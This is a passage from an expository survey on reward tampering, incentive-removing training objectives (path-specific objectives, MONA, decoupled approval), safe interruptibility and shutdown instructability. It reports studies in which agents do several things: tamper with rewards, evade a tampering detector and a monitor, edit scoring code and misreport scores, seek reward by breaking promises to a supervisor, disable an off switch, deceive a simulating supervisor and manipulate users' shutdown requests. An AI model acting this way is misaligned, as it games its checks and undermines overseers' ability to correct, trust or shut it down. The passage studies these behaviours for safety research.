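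Time-inconsistency is a problem here too, because further training can change the predictive model. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model. An agent that ignores them has no incentive to influence the model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

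The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Correct interpretation could be hard if the belief state is the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues argue that it is possible in principle, because if an agent doesn't tamper with its predictive model, the relationship between its beliefs and the world stays stable.

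### Early experiments

Simulators for reinforcement learning normally deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a 3D environment that stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading as well. In the test task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. A standard agent went directly to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator gathered apples and left the blocks alone.

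*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) used this environment to test a training method. A supervisor rates how good each action would be, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise its immediate rating. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

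Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for picking an apple and 0 for moving a block, but moving a block adds 10 to whatever rating the blocks are storing. An agent that asks about the action it carries out will receive 1 for the apple and 10 for the block. With *decoupled approval*, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it carries out. If its policy moves a block with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 10p for the apple and 10p for the block, so the apple remains better by 1.

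The general proof uses the same idea. Policy-gradient training multiplies each rating by the gradient of log π(k), where k is the action being rated and π(k) is the policy's probability of choosing it. A corruption c in the rating adds E[c × ∇ log π(k)] to the average update. Because c depends only on the action carried out, this term equals E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]. The second factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one.

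The table shows how often trained agents tampered in the apple task and their average score on the true reward.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
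| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they came close to the blocks but didn't detour to reach them.

The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering. It reduced the agent's reward and ended the episode if it was more than 50% confident. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46% of episodes.

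The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. An action that raises only its own rating would break this assumption, for example if the agent persuaded the supervisor that persuasion was good. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real situations. In their experiment, the supervisor was a network trained with secure access to the true reward, and most of the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. The experiment shows that decoupling can reduce tampering, but not that people could supply enough accurate ratings.

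It also showed that a designer has to check what the learning algorithm does with the reward, as well as how the reward is defined. The Q-learning version needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without that correction, it can converge to a policy that tampers, even though the feedback function is the same.

### Language models and their graders

Some language models help to grade their own work during training. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model's reward was the grade it gave itself. When Llama wrote summaries in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with an external grader.

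In a third condition, the models still graded themselves but the grades had no effect on the reward. Their grades for summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades determined the reward. The link to the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence. The experiment gave the models direct control of their reward, so it shows that training leads models to exploit such control, but not that a model would find a way to control its reward by itself.

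Agents that write and run code may have to find a way to tamper with the reward themselves. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave language-model agents three machine-learning tasks in workspaces that also contained the scoring code. The agents were told to improve the score, and their instructions didn't mention altering the scoring. They still tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs, and the scores they reported were often higher than the true ones. Using a protected copy of the code to calculate the score prevented the edits from affecting it, but increased the typical running time by about 25–31%.

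It is hard to know how much these edits reveal about the models' aims. Atinafu and Cohen count any change to the scoring script as an attempt, and one of their two models was the very small TinyLlama, which could easily have edited the script by mistake. They also split the runs equally between two agent designs, so a rate of one half could mean that one design always made the edits and the other never did.

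An agent can find a weakness in its test without a prompt about cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) examines agents that come across an exploitable parser, metadata file or scoring script while exploring their workspace to do a task. Tampering may have more lasting effects when agents improve their own *harness*, the software through which a model acts. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that these agents keep their modifications, so each new version inherits any tampering and may add to it.

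A model can also work out what its grader rewards and do that, without altering anything. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, with each copy's documents making the opposite claim about what the grader rewards, and compared how the copies behaved. This intervenes on the model's beliefs to test whether its decisions respond to them.

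They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents claimed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they claimed it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Average sensitivity to the grader across 14 coding tests also rose during training, though the trend varied between tests.

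In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. They chose their transcripts by hand, so this example shows that models can look for their graders but not how often they do.

A model can seek reward without tampering with it, and protecting the reward function would not prevent reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is still a concern here because a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may also try to influence the grader if it gets the chance. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the limit, such a model may try to seize control of the reward process.

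### What the designs leave unsolved

Everitt and colleagues do not expect locks and encryption to hold indefinitely against increasingly capable agents, so they want to remove the incentive to tamper. Atinafu and Cohen found that locking the scoring code was enough to stop tampering by the agents they tested, but they did not model attacks on the operating system. Alternatives to locking are still far from standard practice. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists decoupled feedback and tamper-resistant reward functions as directions worth exploring.

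The 2021 analysis covers agents that learn one fixed task while they act in the world, and it leaves side effects to later work. It examines the objective that designers give an agent, but a trained model may pursue a different one. Removing the incentive to tamper from the designers' objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the model won't tamper with its reward.

The largest remaining problem is specifying a good reward. If the user in the gridworld mistakenly set both parameters to +1, the agent that ignores future changes would accept the correction and then collect everything. The result would be the same as when the standard agent tampers, but the agent would be doing what its reward function was meant to encourage. Direct learning moves the problem to the prior and the likelihood, and the counterfactual approach moves it to the choice of a safe policy. With belief-based rewards,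 the designer has to decide which beliefs count as success. Decoupled approval depends on a supervisor who can judge the long-term consequences of an action that the agent may never take.

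## Training objectives that remove an incentive

A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks can still influence its users' opinions, but doing so does not increase its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, generalizes this idea into a method for training agents that should not use certain variables as a means to an end.

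### Delicate state and stability

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of an environment's state *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. A *subtle* state is hard to write a reward for, and deliberate influence on a *manipulable* state can easily do harm. Their main example is a person's political beliefs. They list several reasons why a state might be subtle:

- There may be no right ranking of its values, or it may be wrong for designers to impose one, as with users' beliefs and preferences.
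- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not trust themselves to describe it.
- The reward may be unenforceable. An agent that rewrites its reward function can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading agent to move a market price could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, just as judges may have to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

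Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward doesn't solve the problem. The small recommender polarises users even though its reward counts only clicks.

Removing the incentive to influence a delicate variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize, but do not test, that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

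### The path-specific objective

The *path-specific objective* scores an action by the return it would bring if the delicate variables had the values they would have had under a default action. If Z is the delicate state, a is the action and ā is the default, the score is

E[U(a, Z(ā))].

The formal definition subtracts the expected return of the default action, which lowers every score by the same amount and so doesn't affect the choice.

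If the default in the small recommender is the neutral post, the objective gives the same scores as the reward for predicted clicks, 5 for the neutral post and 4 for the polarising one. The agent therefore switches to the neutral post.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the designers divide the state at each step into a delicate part Z and a robust part S. They assume a policy for the agent's later actions, so the current action is the only decision left. They then delete the arrows into later delicate states from the current action, later actions and later robust states. Deleting only the arrows from actions would not be enough, because an action could still affect Z through S.

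The resulting diagram has no directed path from the action to any delicate state, so by the test of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. Its actions still affect that state in the real world, but those effects do not change its score.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path always gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as though the person will stay where they are. In that evaluation, pushing them doesn't clear the short path, so the agent takes the long one.

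If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average return to 1.43. They consider such adaptation desirable in many cases. The objective would also give the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

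### Why experiments cannot supply the score

If the agent acts only once, designers can often estimate the score from experiments, given the right causal graph, but they generally can't if it acts over several steps. A 2005 paper by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl shows that the problem arises when an action affects some variable W, and W affects the outcome both along a path that the designers keep and along one that they exclude. In the repeated setting, the robust state after the first action is such a variable, because it affects later rewards both directly, which is a path the designers keep, and through the delicate state, which is a path they exclude.

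Suppose there are two posts, and half of all users finish whichever one they see. Finishing a post changes a user's opinion. On their next visit, users click once if they finished the post and hold the new opinion. Otherwise they don't click.

If one post is the default, scoring the other requires knowing whether a user would finish it and what opinion the same user would have had after the default post. If the same half of users would finish both posts, the score is 0.5. If one half would finish only the default and the other half only the other post, the score is 0. An experiment could not distinguish these cases, because it can show each user only one post first, and in both cases half the users shown either post would finish it.

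A simulator provides the missing information because its designers know the functions and can run the same user twice with the same random inputs. Without a simulator, calculating the score requires an assumption about how a user's responses to the two posts are related. If the responses were independent, for example, the score would be 0.25. Weaker assumptions may only give bounds on the score.

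In practice, designers also need an estimate of how the delicate state would develop under the default. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three sources:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen to the delicate state under a policy that the designers trust. They consider this the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulator.
- A *state baseline* is a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself.
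- A *fixed state* holds the delicate state at one value, such as its initial value.

A wrong estimate may lead the agent to choose badly, but it does not create a path from the action to the delicate state. This holds only if the estimate does not depend on anything the action affects.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in a simulation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and a click makes that type of user more likely to return. Farquhar et al. treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service but shouldn't try to change tastes.

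Over 2,000 steps, a population of neural networks learned to recommend articles. Every 10 steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This selection created the unwanted incentive, because a network scored higher if its earlier recommendations had made its users more predictable. The path-specific versions changed the score used for selection. The fixed-state version, for example, calculated the score as though users still had their initial preferences.

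Across 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by the end of training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training time rose by less than 15%.

Preferences still drifted, because in this simulation even random recommendations change users' tastes. An accurate recommender changes them faster, since it keeps showing people the topics they already like. The experiment shows that the method can remove the drift caused by the incentive in a simulation where the designers know exactly how preferences change. It doesn't show how large that drift would be for real users.

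Krueger and colleagues had tried to remove the same incentive by moving each network to a different group of users at every step. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found that this slowed learning and reduced drift at first, but made the networks more accurate in the long run, which led to more drift.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several earlier designs also amount to choosing a delicate state and a value to hold it at.

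| Earlier proposal | Delicate state | Value used in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for predicted clicks | User's opinion | The original opinion |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Reward function | The current function |
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward function | The function that would be in force under a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | Process that produces the ratings | Its state under a second action drawn from the same policy |
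| Moving networks between groups of users | Users' preferences | The preferences of a group that another network has influenced |

These proposals therefore all assume stability, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption. It seems more reasonable for a reward function stored on a separate computer than for a user's tastes.

### Side effects, defaults and correlated variables

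Stability is hard to establish because no finite set of tests can show that a state is stable, although one harmful example is enough to show that it is unstable. A manipulable state is also never stable under every possible behaviour, so designers have to judge which behaviours are likely.

The choice of default is another judgement, and it can determine what the agent does. With the original click formula, the neutral post scores one click higher whichever post is the default. But suppose polarised users gave polarising posts two extra clicks. With a neutral default, the scores would still be 5 for the neutral post and 4 for the polarising one. With a polarising default, they would be 7.4 and 7.6, so the agent would polarise its users. A company that used its existing system as the default could build that system's effects into the new one.

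Armstrong and Gorman object that an agent may influence a variable systematically without any incentive to do so. In their example of the mace, a player's skill served as a proxy for the player's ranking of the weapons, and they argue that this problem is general. An action that raises revenue by changing opinions will often also change something else, such as what the user knows, which the predictor can use as a proxy.

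How serious this is depends on the data. To score the polarising post, a predictor has to estimate how often people click on it when it hasn't polarised them. In the small recommender, 40% of users are not susceptible, and they click 4 times, which is the right score. If the post polarised everyone, there would be no such users. The data would then fit equally well with the post getting 8 clicks whatever people's opinions. A predictor that learned this explanation would score the post 8, and the agent would polarise everyone.

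A perfect predictor would not fully answer the objection, because the content that interests people most may also change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give the example of a user whose favourite content happens to be radicalising. Suppose each user prefers posts one notch more extreme than their own views, and then adopts the views in the post. If the objective holds opinions at their current value, the best post is always one notch further on, and ten posts move the user ten notches. Holding opinions at their *initial* value would stop the drift after one notch, but the agent would then ignore any later change of mind, including changes it did not cause.

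One reply to Armstrong and Gorman's post was that the redesign still helps, because the agent puts less effort into changing opinions than one that maximises real clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept the objection as a stability problem and suggest using path-specific agents to study such side effects. Armstrong and Gorman point to one of Armstrong's designs, which bases the counterfactual on a random future event. The event is independent of everything the agent does now, so no present variable can serve as a proxy for it. This avoids the problem but does not directly help with a user's opinions, because the agent's actions affect them.

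Designers also have to draw the causal graph, observe at least part of the delicate state, and decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe choosing the delicate variables as a complicated ethical decision.

### Removing incentives over future steps

*Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA) doesn't require designers to identify the delicate state. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise the rewards from that step onwards. MONA trains it to maximise only

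r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent still acts over complete episodes. Before each training update, the designers cut the episodes into single steps and add the approval, so a later reward never reinforces an earlier action.

In the causal influence diagram for one action, the only utility nodes are therefore the immediate reward and the approval. No path leads from the action through later states to either node, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on those states. It does have such an incentive on the approval, and might try to mislead the overseer about the action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues regard the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

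"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two of them use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in those two both methods receive the same rewards.

**Writing tests and code.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

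The model summarised a loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. The designers didn't want the model to use nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. But the "correct" decisions in the data matched nationality every time and matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

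The ordinary model scored higher than this by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor hardly ever noticed. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change had almost no effect on its score. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

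In a gridworld, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA removed that behavior, so its success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering it.

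Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, were inconclusive because agents trained in the ordinary way never settled on the collusion the researchers had expected.

### What approval can be based on

MONA stops working if the approval depends on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a separate, frozen model made from each summary. The agent learned to sway the frozen model with the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. This arrangement resembles decoupled approval because the agent no longer coordinates with its own later actions, but the agent can still exploit the real effects of its summaries.

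The safest approach is for the overseer to reward an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. This is very restrictive, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and then divides the credit among the agent's actions has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

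The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still do better than imitation. If the approval equals the expected future return of an expert's policy, the best MONA policy does at least as well as the expert from every state.

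Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise over several steps. In the gridworld, this made the agent more likely to complete the task when the approval was inaccurate, but also more likely to block the camera.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that contains the expected answer to every test. An agent trained with MONA might also still carry out a longer hack, either because it stumbles on a first part that looks good in itself or because it has other goals that this training did not give it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time and to improve their monitoring instead. They proposed it for much more capable systems, whose reward hacking people may be unable to detect.

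In the gridworld experiments, the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy's approval with approval from classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and hacking.

| Agent | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
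| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath ran most configurations only once, and points out that an agent which fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

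## Interruption, shutdown and human control

People will sometimes need to stop an agent in the middle of a task, even if its objective is well designed. If the agent is still learning, the interruption becomes part of its experience, and it may learn to avoid future interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. If we treat each job as a separate episode, going outside earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from these results will stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

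### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. During an interruption, the robot follows a policy π_INT, such as "stop moving". Its behaviour as a whole is

θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a | s),

where π is the robot's own policy, I(s) indicates whether state s calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often interruptions take effect.

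An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, its policy π comes to perform as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. It should act as if nobody will interrupt it again. The limit θ on the probability of interruption has to start below 1, so that the agent can learn what happens without interruptions, but it can approach 1 over time.

An agent that maximises the rewards it actually receives does not meet this definition. In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or enter a second state and earn 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, these options are worth 1.8 and 2. If interruptions cancel the reward at least half the time in the second state, entering it is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. The agent therefore stays in the first state and is never interrupted.

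Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is not, but that a small change to Sarsa makes it so. They also proved a weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, so even a very capable agent need not learn to resist interruption.

### Actions that someone else can change

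*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any situation where an agent carries out a different action from the one its policy chose. A *modified-action Markov decision process* adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without modification, P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s).

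The function can represent interruptions, safety constraints, worn-out motors or a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. It takes the whole policy as input, so what happens in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another.

Langlois and Everitt identify two ways in which a learning algorithm might avoid modifications that reduce its reward:

- With an *adversarial state incentive*, it favours policies that lead to states where modifications are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch.
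- With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it favours policies whose form prevents a modification, for example by making a network look harmless to the supervisor.

Adversarial policy incentives and adversarial state incentives both require a response incentive on P_A, since the algorithm has to learn different policies for different modifications. In the causal influence diagram, P_A has an arrow to the policy and an arrow to each executed action. The policy affects an executed action directly, which allows an adversarial policy incentive. It also affects later states, where P_A influences further actions, and this allows an adversarial state incentive. An objective that leaves out some of these arrows can remove one or both incentives.

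### What each learning rule optimises

Q-learning and Sarsa keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from executing action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target, which is the reward r plus the estimated value of the next state s′, discounted by γ. When actions can be modified, Sarsa has two natural versions, because the next action a′ in its target can be either the action the policy selects or the action the agent actually executes.

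| Method | Update target | Where the next action comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest estimate |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The agent's policy π |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The executed actions, P_A(· \| π, s′) |

The Q-learning target does not contain P_A, so the equations Q-learning solves and the optimal policies are the same as for the unmodified process. For the warehouse robot, the best action outside is to carry a box, which is worth 1. With no discounting, the target for going out is 0 + 1 = 1, which is more than 0.6, so the robot goes out however often people interrupt it.

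**Virtual Sarsa.** This target doesn't contain P_A either. It evaluates the policy as if the agent always executed its own choices. A policy is optimal in the unmodified process if it is greedy with respect to its own values in that process. The robot again goes outside. Virtual Sarsa uses the same correction as Orseau and Armstrong's safe version of Sarsa.

Empirical Sarsa's target includes interruptions at the next step, so going out is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and the robot stays inside. But when the robot picks its current action, it compares the values of *executed* actions, as though nothing could modify its choice. It therefore has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

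**Direct reward maximisation.** Evolution strategies and other black-box methods try out whole policies and keep those with the highest expected return, E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]. Those returns reflect every effect of P_A, so these methods can have both incentives.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policies described here if the agent *executes* every action in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa also needs its equations to have a solution, which they sometimes don't. In one counterexample, action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with −2, and action 3 gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the policy always chooses action 3, the supervisor replaces it with action 2. Action 3 is therefore the best choice unless the policy always chooses it, in which case it is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, where 0.9 is the discount factor. As a result, no policy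 is greedy with respect to its own values.

### A supervisor who runs simulations

To show how the methods differ, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent chooses between a real and a simulated task. It gets the task it didn't choose 10% of the time. In the real task, it can complete the job for a reward of 2 or exploit a flaw in the reward function for 3. In the simulated task, the corresponding rewards are 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, for a reward of −3.

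They trained each method 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of any given method ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the environment. The last two columns are for two gridworlds introduced in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017).

| Method | Task chosen | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
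|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest agent that chose the real task and always completed the job would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well only in the simulation, an example of an adversarial policy incentive. Empirical Sarsa could only avoid the real task. It could not find the evolution strategy's policy because it valued completing the simulated task at 0 and exploiting it at 1, and did not account for what the supervisor would infer.

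Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best of the four despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

### Why the on-policy label is not enough

In the off-switch gridworld, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. One tile on its route has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends, but the agent can take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues found that A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not.

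A2C is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn about one policy while following another. Leike and colleagues used this distinction to explain their results, but Langlois and Everitt's results contradict it. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores modifications, just like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but only the evolution strategy learned to deceive the supervisor. What matters is whether the objective evaluates future actions that the agent would execute or ones that it would choose. (Virtual Sarsa was less stable than this suggests. Some of its runs in the off-switch gridworld switched back and forth between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt put down to a fixed learning rate.)

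Rainbow ignored the interruptions only if it updated its estimate for the action it actually took, not the one it proposed. If it recorded the proposed action instead, the interruption would look like part of the environment. Leike and colleagues also had to stop Rainbow from adding up rewards over several steps, as it normally does, because those rewards depend on the actions it actually takes, which makes the method partly on-policy.

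### The price of ignoring modifications

The whisky gridworld shows the drawback of ignoring modifications to an agent's actions. An agent on its way to gold worth 50 points can drink whisky for an extra 5, after which 90% of its actions are random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa drink it, because these algorithms evaluate the rest of the journey as though the agent will walk straight to the gold. A robot trained with either algorithm would likewise not learn to protect its motors if it treated motor damage as a modification of its actions.

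None of the four methods behaves well in both gridworlds. To get the right behaviour in each, a designer has to decide which changes count as modifications and which count as part of the environment. If Q-learning records the action it *chose* before the whisky's effects, it will learn that drinking makes the gold harder to reach. But this works only if the modification depends on the action the policy chose in the current state, so it can't be used if the supervisor inspects the whole policy, as in the simulation experiment.

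Ignoring interruptions also doesn't ensure that the off switch keeps working, or that a person uses it at the right time. An agent could leave the off switch alone and still mislead the person who decides whether to use it.

### Corrigibility and shutdown instructability

Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that agents should be *corrigible*. A corrigible agent tolerates correction and preferably helps with it. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down, even if it creates other agents. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines part of this in terms of behaviour.

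Their *shutdown problem* is a structural causal influence model with a path D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. The agent makes a decision D₁ that may influence the person's request H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down, and then chooses its response D₂. S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down, and U is the person's utility. S is separate from D₂ because an agent that has created uncontrollable copies might try to shut everything down and fail.

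A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent shuts down whenever someone asks, including in situations where they normally wouldn't.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that E[U] < E[U_{S=0}], where U_{S=0} is their utility if the agent shuts down. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
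- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level of utility. This prevents the agent from becoming so indispensable that nobody dares to shut it down.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the agent does not harm the person on average. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so U = U_{S=0}. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. E[U] is therefore at least E[U_{S=0}], and caution ensures that E[U_{S=0}] is at least 0.

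Obedience covers most of what Soares and colleagues asked for, since the agent must keep the shutdown mechanism working and its subagents under control. But shutdown instructability permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the benefits outweigh the harm, a vigilant person need not ask it to stop. Corrigibility also concerns what an agent tries to do, while Carey and Everitt's definition can be tested without knowing the agent's intentions.

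### A chatbot that can change the request

Carey and Everitt use a chatbot as their running example. Suppose half its users gain 1 from a conversation, the other half lose 1, and shutdown gives everyone 0. Users normally ask for shutdown exactly when the conversation is bad for them, but the chatbot can manipulate them into asking for the opposite.

| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | User's average utility | Average if users only want to be obeyed |
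|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | No | −0.5 | 1 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | No | Yes | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't manipulate, never shut down | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |

All four policies are cautious, because shutdown harms nobody, but only the policy in the top row is shutdown instructable. Users still count as vigilant when the chatbot manipulates them and does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down for everyone the conversation would harm, so users never fail to make a request they needed to make.

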